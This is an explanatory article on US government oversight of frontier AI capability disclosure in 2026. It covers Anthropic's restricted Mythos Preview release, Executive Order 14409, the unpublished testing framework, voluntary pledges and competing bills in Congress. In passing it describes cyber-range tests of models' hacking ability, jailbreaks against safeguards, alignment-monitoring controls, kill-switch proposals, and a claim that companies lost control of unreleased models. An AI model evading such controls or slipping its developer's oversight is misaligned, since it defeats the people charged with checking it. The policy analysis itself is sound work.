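# Government oversight of frontier AI capability disclosure and the limits of voluntary access programmes

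## Capability disclosure, restricted access and the federal bodies involved

Companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release, and some of the findings concern national security, such as how well a model breaks into computers or how much it would help someone make a chemical weapon. Capability disclosure means telling a government, chosen outsiders or the public about such findings. A few American states require some disclosure by law. Congress has passed no such law, so federal officials depend largely on what companies agree to tell them.

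Government oversight of frontier AI disclosure became a pressing question in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Over the next eight months the White House set up a voluntary testing framework, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two later models, and obtained safety pledges from six companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described this outcome as staying with self-regulation.

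People have taken four positions on these events. Some want disclosure to remain voluntary, by agreement between developers and federal agencies. Others want a federal statute that would let the government block a dangerous release. Defenders of state disclosure laws want states to keep the power to require disclosure, while their opponents want a single national standard that would displace state law (pre-emption). The legal question of how much the president can already compel under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes bears on all four positions.

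### Frontier models and how testers measure them

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and the models that qualify change quickly. Mythos Preview was at the frontier in April, and on 9 June Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better on cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

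Officials have not publicly defined which AI models count as frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models pass, using a classified test. The White House then wrote a framework to carry out the order but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited people briefed on the framework, who said that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A closed-source model is one whose developer keeps the trained parameters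 private and sells access. The framework excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A company reading only the public documents could not tell whether its next model counts and would have to ask.

A capability evaluation tests how well a model performs a task. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. DualChem is a 600-question chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and they were generally about 50% accurate on the dual-use questions (those whose answers could serve good or harmful ends), with the best reaching roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without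 having the skill.

DualChem also shows why one number is rarely enough. Testers want to know both what a model can do and whether it will do it for anyone who asks. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters and monitoring; these measures are called safeguards, and a prompt that gets past them is a jailbreak. In Scale's tests, models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it most of the time. Testers need a version of the model with the safeguards turned down to measure its underlying ability, and the product as sold to measure what a member of the public could extract. The two versions can give very different results.

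Written questions reveal little about a model's hacking ability, so testers build something for it to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are small, undefended simulations of company networks. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to plan and carry out a long attack. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of two ranges. It completed "The Last Ones" six times and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on that range could easily be luck, so the first completion of "Cooling Tower" is the more informative result.

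AISI cautioned that its ranges have no active defenders, lack common defensive tools and carry no penalty for setting off an alarm. Success on them therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly protected systems, but not how it would fare against good defences. The scores also came from a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model than the one AISI had tested earlier. A test result applies only to the version tested, and the developer can go on improving the model under the same name, and use it inside the company, without any new release to prompt another test.

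### Why one skill serves attackers and defenders

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at finding software flaws came with its skill at programming. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page explains that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix the software's vulnerabilities.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers did not intend. A vulnerability that the makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code that triggers the mistake to some effect. The effect may be small, such as reading memory that should be off limits. This kind of building block is called an exploit primitive, and a serious break-in often chains several together to take control of the machine. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability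 to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's greatest worry in its internal testing was that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into primitives and then combine the primitives into complete attacks.

A program's maintainer has to find a mistake, establish that it matters (often by writing an exploit), write a patch and get users to install it. An attacker does much of the first half of the same work. This makes safeguards hard to design, because a request to look for flaws in code can read the same whether it comes from the maintainer or an attacker. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic conceded that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of such abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either.

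Attack and defence are alike until a flaw has to be patched. An attacker can act as soon as an exploit works, but a defender is safe only once the patch has reached the machines that need it. Anthropic considers checking, reporting and patching flaws to be the slow part of security work now that models can find them in bulk. A head start gives defenders more time for this work.

American intelligence and military agencies break into foreign networks as well as protecting their own, and they are known to stockpile exploits for later use. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One that an agency exploiting a flaw in an adversary's network would also have to defend American infrastructure against it (*Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*). An agency that receives a model for testing may therefore have its own uses for the flaws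 the model finds.

### Restricted access as a middle course

In a restricted-access programme, a developer gives a model only to organisations it has vetted, often called trusted partners. This gives defenders a head start. General release would have given Mythos Preview to attackers and defenders on the same day. Keeping it secret would have left the flaws unrepaired, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for restriction on the day of the announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out that a company whose model outperforms its rivals' has little to lose by holding it back, and can build publicity while it prepares a commercial launch.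 Partners pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text), although Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. The decision to restrict a model is consistent with a security motive, a commercial one or both.

### Disclosure, testing, approval and limits on use

Phrases like "government review of AI models" can refer to any of four arrangements, each of which can exist without the others. Much of the argument in Washington is about which of them a given rule includes.

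When a developer discloses test results, it provides a written account of tests it ran itself, usually in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview while withholding the model from the public, so outside readers could question the methods but could not rerun the tests.

Developers give outside testers access by handing over the model itself or a connection to it. The Commerce Department's testing centre has had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and later renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The newer agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security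 testing*. The 2024 agreements gave officials access but made no provision for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted.

A stronger form of oversight would require an authority to approve a model before its developer may release it, much as the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a drug company may sell it in the United States. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no such system. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, read the order as giving the government no veto and leaving developers in control of when they release their models. Practice could still differ from the text. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine wondered whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions, and by October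 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Limits on use determine who may use a model once it has left the developer. Either the company or the government can set them. Anthropic, for example, makes partners meet its security requirements. In June 2026 the government used an export control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released. Existing customers lost their access, whereas refusing approval would have stopped a launch.

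The June order combines testing access with a limit on use. A developer may give officials up to 30 days to test a covered model before it goes to trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order does not require the developer or the government to publish the test results.

### The federal bodies

Responsibility is spread across several departments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department, which describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The center began as the AI Safety Institute. By late October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies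 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models count as covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal systems and helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend theirs. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, coordinates cyber policy and reportedly briefed leading developers before Trump signed the order. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse where agencies and companies are to share work on finding and patching flaws.

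The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices and can act against a company that misdescribes its product. The Pentagon, formally the Department of Defense and since 2025 also called the Department of War, buys AI for the military. Early in 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to loosen its rules on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

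By December, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force was also dealing directly with the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

### Chronology, April to December 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview for Project Glasswing partners only.
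- **5 May:** CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- **Later in June:** The government orders the suspension of all access to both models.
- **4 August:** White House staff go through the finished, unpublished testing framework with companies.
- **29 September:** Six companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.
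- **8 November:** PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report of CAISI staff answering informally to a White House office.
- **3 December:** The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor.

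## The case for voluntary disclosure

The Trump administration wants developers to tell the government what their models can do, but does not want a law requiring them to. Supporters argue that delay would help China, that officials understand the models less well than the companies do, and that companies have their own reasons to cooperate. They also fear that the largest firms would end up writing any mandatory rules.

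### Speed, expertise and incentives

Trump put speed first when he stated the purpose of Executive Order 14409. He credited the American lead in AI to talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and named "global AI dominance" as a goal alongside national security. An American approval process would delay American companies, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could release models at any time.

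The harm from a delay depends on the size of the lead. On Anthropic's estimate of a 6 to 12 month lead for Mythos Preview, a 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead, and a 30-day wait between a twelfth and a sixth. These figures probably overstate the harm, because a developer can still use an unreleased model internally to build the next one. But it loses customers, including foreign ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) applied the same reasoning to the administration's own limits on releases, warning in June that they could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models.

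One argument for voluntary disclosure is that officials lack the expertise to regulate well. Trump told reporters in September that the models are very complex and that it is hard for outsiders to get into them. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House task force report. A statute that listed today's dangerous capabilities could become outdated just as quickly. But officials' lack of expertise is a better argument against letting them approve models than against requiring companies to inform them, since officials who know little benefit most from the information.

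Supporters also point out that companies already cooperate through testing agreements with CAISI. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a proposal by policy analysts Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for developers to share any model with materially new capabilities with the government a few weeks before public release. The government could use the time to identify threats and respond through existing channels, and Congress would not have to pass a new law.

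David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI "czar" and still an adviser, thinks product liability enforced by the courts should keep AI companies careful, rather than an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company that expects to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to find out what the model can do before its customers do. Sacks also suggested that fears of harm were overblown, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

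Companies take the threat of lawsuits seriously. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, Anthropic told investors that it was unclear which laws would apply, and an uncertain penalty is a weak incentive. Liability can also discourage disclosure, because a plaintiff can cite a written finding that a model is dangerous. The Hugging Face case is also evidence against relying on companies to police themselves. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the breach.

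### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's leading companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks accuses Anthropic of this. In October he attacked a safety bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill would classify a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

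Much of the argument depends on the word "eventually". Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches smaller companies every year, and a reporting duty that a large developer hardly notices could take up much of a start-up's time. The proposed threshold is also low by American standards, at a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives for the previous federal rules. But Congress could deal with this objection by setting a higher threshold and letting an agency update it. Sacks has shown that one bill may cover too many companies, but not that every mandatory rule would.

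### The argument for open-weight models

Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft worry instead that Washington will restrict open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which large technology companies, the military and federal agencies came to depend on. In the version Microsoft (2026) published, they argue that American leadership will be judged by whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem, "not by one frontier AI model". They also argue that open weights increase competition and give users more control over the technology they rely on.

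The signatories also dispute that closed models are the safe choice, because these models "can be breached, misused, or fail" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Some developers of closed models complain that rivals unlawfully extract value from their systems. The signatories accept that concern but want targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than sweeping restrictions on techniques that other developers use legitimately.

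Many of the open-weights letter's signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the letter came four days after reports of a renewed push in the administration to ban Chinese models. Self-interest does not explain all the support, though. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August, Willison counted 235 signatories.

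The signatories give Washington reasons not to ban or license open-weight models, but those reasons offer much less support for letting developers keep test results that show dangerous capabilities from the government. Testing before release arguably matters more for these models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded or add a filter to them later.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

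Trump put the voluntary approach into Section 3 of the June order. He gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to consult other officials and create a classified test and a framework for working with developers.

Subsection 3(a) requires officials to build a benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". Before deciding which models are covered, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that gave excellent help with a chemical weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

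Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Lawyers at Ropes & Gray noted that the public will be unable to comment on the classified criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards. They also thought foreign developers might hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

Subsection 3(b) lists what developers "would be able to" do under the framework. They can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. They can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. They can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the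 order gives no criteria for choosing partners.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before a developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", not before its public release. Press reports often get this wrong. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and the first to get the model. A developer that gave officials a model on 1 March could pass it to banks and power companies on 31 March, and to the public at any later date, or never. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

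Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer officials a week. The text does not cover a developer that plans to skip the trusted partners and release a model to everyone at once. It also does not state whether officials lose access when the period ends.

Subsection 3(c) is the administration's main evidence that the system is voluntary. Under it, nothing in Section 3 may be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause applies only to Section 3. Under Section 5, the agencies keep every power that other laws give them, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use the order to sue officials who held up its launch for more than 30 days.

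An earlier draft would have given officials much more time. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the versions. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, and it gave the Commerce Secretary no direct role. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, suggested that Sacks had won the delay but lost the wider dispute, since Trump then signed practically the same document. In his view, the industry's general fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory had not eased.

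### The unpublished framework

The framework that officials wrote under this section is seven pages long, and the public has not seen any of it. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

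Axios reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which fits the description by the advocacy group Protect Democracy. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code. If these accounts are right, companies that publish their models' weights have avoided even a voluntary review. An open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could then reach the public without government testing under the framework.

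Protect Democracy requested the White House AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish it, Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

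On 30 October, the White House refused to release any of the 30 AI framework records that officials had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reviews the government's index of them. One is the framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order dated 24 May, which the government offered as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore already clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November.

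### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) agreed to four things:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends;
- an internal team with enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems;
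- assessment by an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to review the company's progress.

The administration announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but listed questions it left unanswered.

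The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published some, which Stan sets out. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Semafor, adds that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

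These steps could help companies understand their own models better. They do less for disclosure, since none of the published deadlines covers sharing an auditor's findings with the government or the public, so a company could meet them all without telling outsiders anything new about what its models can do.

### Whether a company can refuse

The main objection to the voluntary approach is that companies may not really be free to say no. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, bases this claim on events in June. Two weeks after the Commerce Department's export control order of 12 June against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had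 given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI did what officials asked, although no rule required it to. Officials had not yet finished the framework, and the order gave them no power to delay a public launch. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company, but it had just seen a rival lose access to its own market, which gave it good reason to comply.

Just Security offers another explanation, which is that large developers cooperate because they benefit. A company that helps choose the trusted partners gains influence over who can use the best models, and government involvement makes it look responsible. Altman publicly endorsed the June order, and one OpenAI executive said the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Fear and advantage may both have played a part, but neither is a secure basis for disclosure, because a company's willingness to share could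 change with its relations with the White House.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reasonably reply that OpenAI's restricted launch lasted about two weeks and that the company felt free to complain about it in public. More importantly, the pressure came from export control law, which Congress passed long before the order and which officials could use whether or not disclosure was voluntary. A licensing statute would give the same officials another means of pressure. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power". The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to guard against abuse of that power with safeguards such as mandatory disclosure and court review.

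This reply shows that a statute could also be abused, but the present arrangement is still not voluntary in practice. Although the order leaves developers free to refuse, after June they had to consider what else the government might do if they refused.

### Whether the framework needs to be secret

Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders cannot check whether officials are following their own rules. The government told Protect Democracy that releasing the documents could cause "grave damage to national security". It also said it had drawn the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. Both reasons have some merit. A published benchmark would show adversaries which skills the NSA worries about and let developers tailor their models' training to it. A list of partners would tell attackers which organisations had early access to a powerful hacking tool.

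But these reasons do not obviously justify withholding everything. The government withheld the framework partly under the FOIA exemption for classified information, although Constantin had reported in August that the framework itself was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only part of it.

De Mooy, who thinks security review before release is reasonable in principle, points to export controls as a model. For decades the government has published technical thresholds for products such as encryption and computer hardware, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI, without revealing test questions or partners' names, by publishing which kinds of capability trigger a review, how long a review can last, how developers can appeal, and how many models it reviews each year and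 with what results.

Secrecy also weakens the argument about regulatory capture. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the companies that have read the rules, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The three companies that reviewed the draft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are among the largest in the field, and Sacks accuses one of them of trying to write the law. The administration could reply that the framework does not apply to smaller developers until they build a covered model. But a start-up near the threshold would have to negotiate over rules that its biggest competitors saw first. If the rules had gone through Congress, it could at least have read the bill and lobbied against it.

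## The case for a federal statute with power to block releases

Supporters of a federal statute want Congress to make developers disclose what frontier models can do and submit those models to testing. They also want the law to let an official block a dangerous release on grounds it specifies. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals, but Congress had passed none.

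### What a law would add

A statute would put the rules for government review on the public record. In the summer of 2026, a group of senators had to write to the White House to ask for its current criteria. The agency implementing a statute would normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it.

A statute would also apply to a class of developers instead of to one company at a time. In June, officials ordered Anthropic to suspend two models but only asked OpenAI to limit a launch. They may have had good reasons, but there was no public rule to check their decisions against. Voluntary pledges are also uneven. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment, and a seventh that built a frontier model would have no obligations under it. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wants independent monitors inside AI companies, and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress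 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can require them for every developer.

A statute could also make court review more effective. If it states what an official must find before blocking a model, a judge can compare the finding with the evidence and overturn an order the evidence does not support. Executive Order 14409 gives developers no rights that they could enforce in this way. But a case can take many months, and a frontier model may be out of date by the time its developer wins. Court review would protect developers most if the law set short deadlines for a hearing, or if the prospect of losing made officials more careful before issuing an order.

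Finally, supporters argue that companies may stop cooperating voluntarily. A coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, made this argument in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. The groups wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They credited the companies with progress on voluntary agreements, but complained that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before a company starts using them internally, a stage that the June order does not mention.

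### Support in both parties

Republicans have sponsored several of the bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party. Obernolte's reasons were partly commercial. He said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" and protect Americans from catastrophe, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

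On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This kind of power applies to models already in use, which a check before release cannot cover.

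Senators from both parties were also working on a safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. It would also put AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

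### Dario Amodei's outline

Some developers want a statute too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He has an interest in what the law says because it would regulate his company.

The proposed statute would require developers to assess the risks of their models, and outsiders would test the models and audit the companies. Evaluators would also work inside each company with access like an employee's, so they could see how a model behaves during development without relying on what the company chose to send them. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators on these terms.

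The other two elements concern speed. The first is a limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. The second is a general power to pace development at the frontier. Amodei would let the government block risky training, and would have a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This goes well beyond disclosure, since a company could still have to wait even if it reported every test result honestly and kept the model from the public.

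Amodei also addressed two concessions that companies often seek in exchange for regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. A developer that failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the resulting harm. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic for moving too fast, strongly agreed with both points.

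In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's role after an earlier essay in September had called for companies to slow down. Karpf accepted that competition makes companies more careless, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

The effect of Amodei's waiting period on Anthropic's lead is hard to predict. A company that had just made a large advance would have to wait, which would give its competitors time to catch up. But they would face the same wait after their own advances, so they would find it harder to overtake. A binding rule would also spare Anthropic the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

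### Three proposals in Congress

Trahan's proposal has changed the most. In June she and Obernolte published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

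In July the two sponsors took the rules on frontier models out of that draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill would have placed more duties on larger developers, including risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supported the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on those subjects but left states most of their authority over how people use AI.

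Trahan announced a revised version of the bill on 19 November, releasing a section-by-section summary and promising the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan has said they are still talking. His absence matters because much of the July bill's promise came from its support in both parties.

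The other two proposals are newer. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and considered SAFE the strongest.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
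|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced models; the July bill set duties by company size | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models, including models for internal use |
| What developers must provide | Independent evaluations; the July bill also required model cards, risk plans and incident reports | Independent evaluations | Safety frameworks, incident reports and access for government evaluators |
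| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government may block a model | By stopping a dangerous one | By withholding approval, which every advanced model needs | By order of the Commerce Secretary |
| Effect on state law | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |
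| Status in early December 2026 | Summary published 19 November; not law | Introduced in the Senate; not law | Discussion draft; not law |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that assesses models under government supervision. All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department in charge of evaluations.

The biggest practical difference is what happens when officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a model stays unreleased until someone approves it, so an overworked regulator would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. Under FRONTIER, a developer could go ahead unless the government stepped in, so the same regulator might let a dangerous model through. Under SAFE, which falls between the two, models would have to meet government standards and evaluators would test them before release, but officials would have to act to block one. The Institute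 for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a requirement for testing before release is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

The institute also questioned the reliance on private testers, suggesting that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors. That supports SAFE's approach. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that the July FRONTIER Act addressed the risk of assessors favouring developers by forbidding material misrepresentations in their reports and ordering an annual government study of their independence from the AI industry. Such a study would help Congress correct problems in the assessment market, but only after assessors had been approving models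 for a year or more.

SAFE would also regulate more of a company's internal operations than MONITOR. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, whereas MONITOR requires approval only for release. CAISI could also require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's speed limit has the same aim, but he suggests a waiting period measured in days, while SAFE would let CAISI set the limits.

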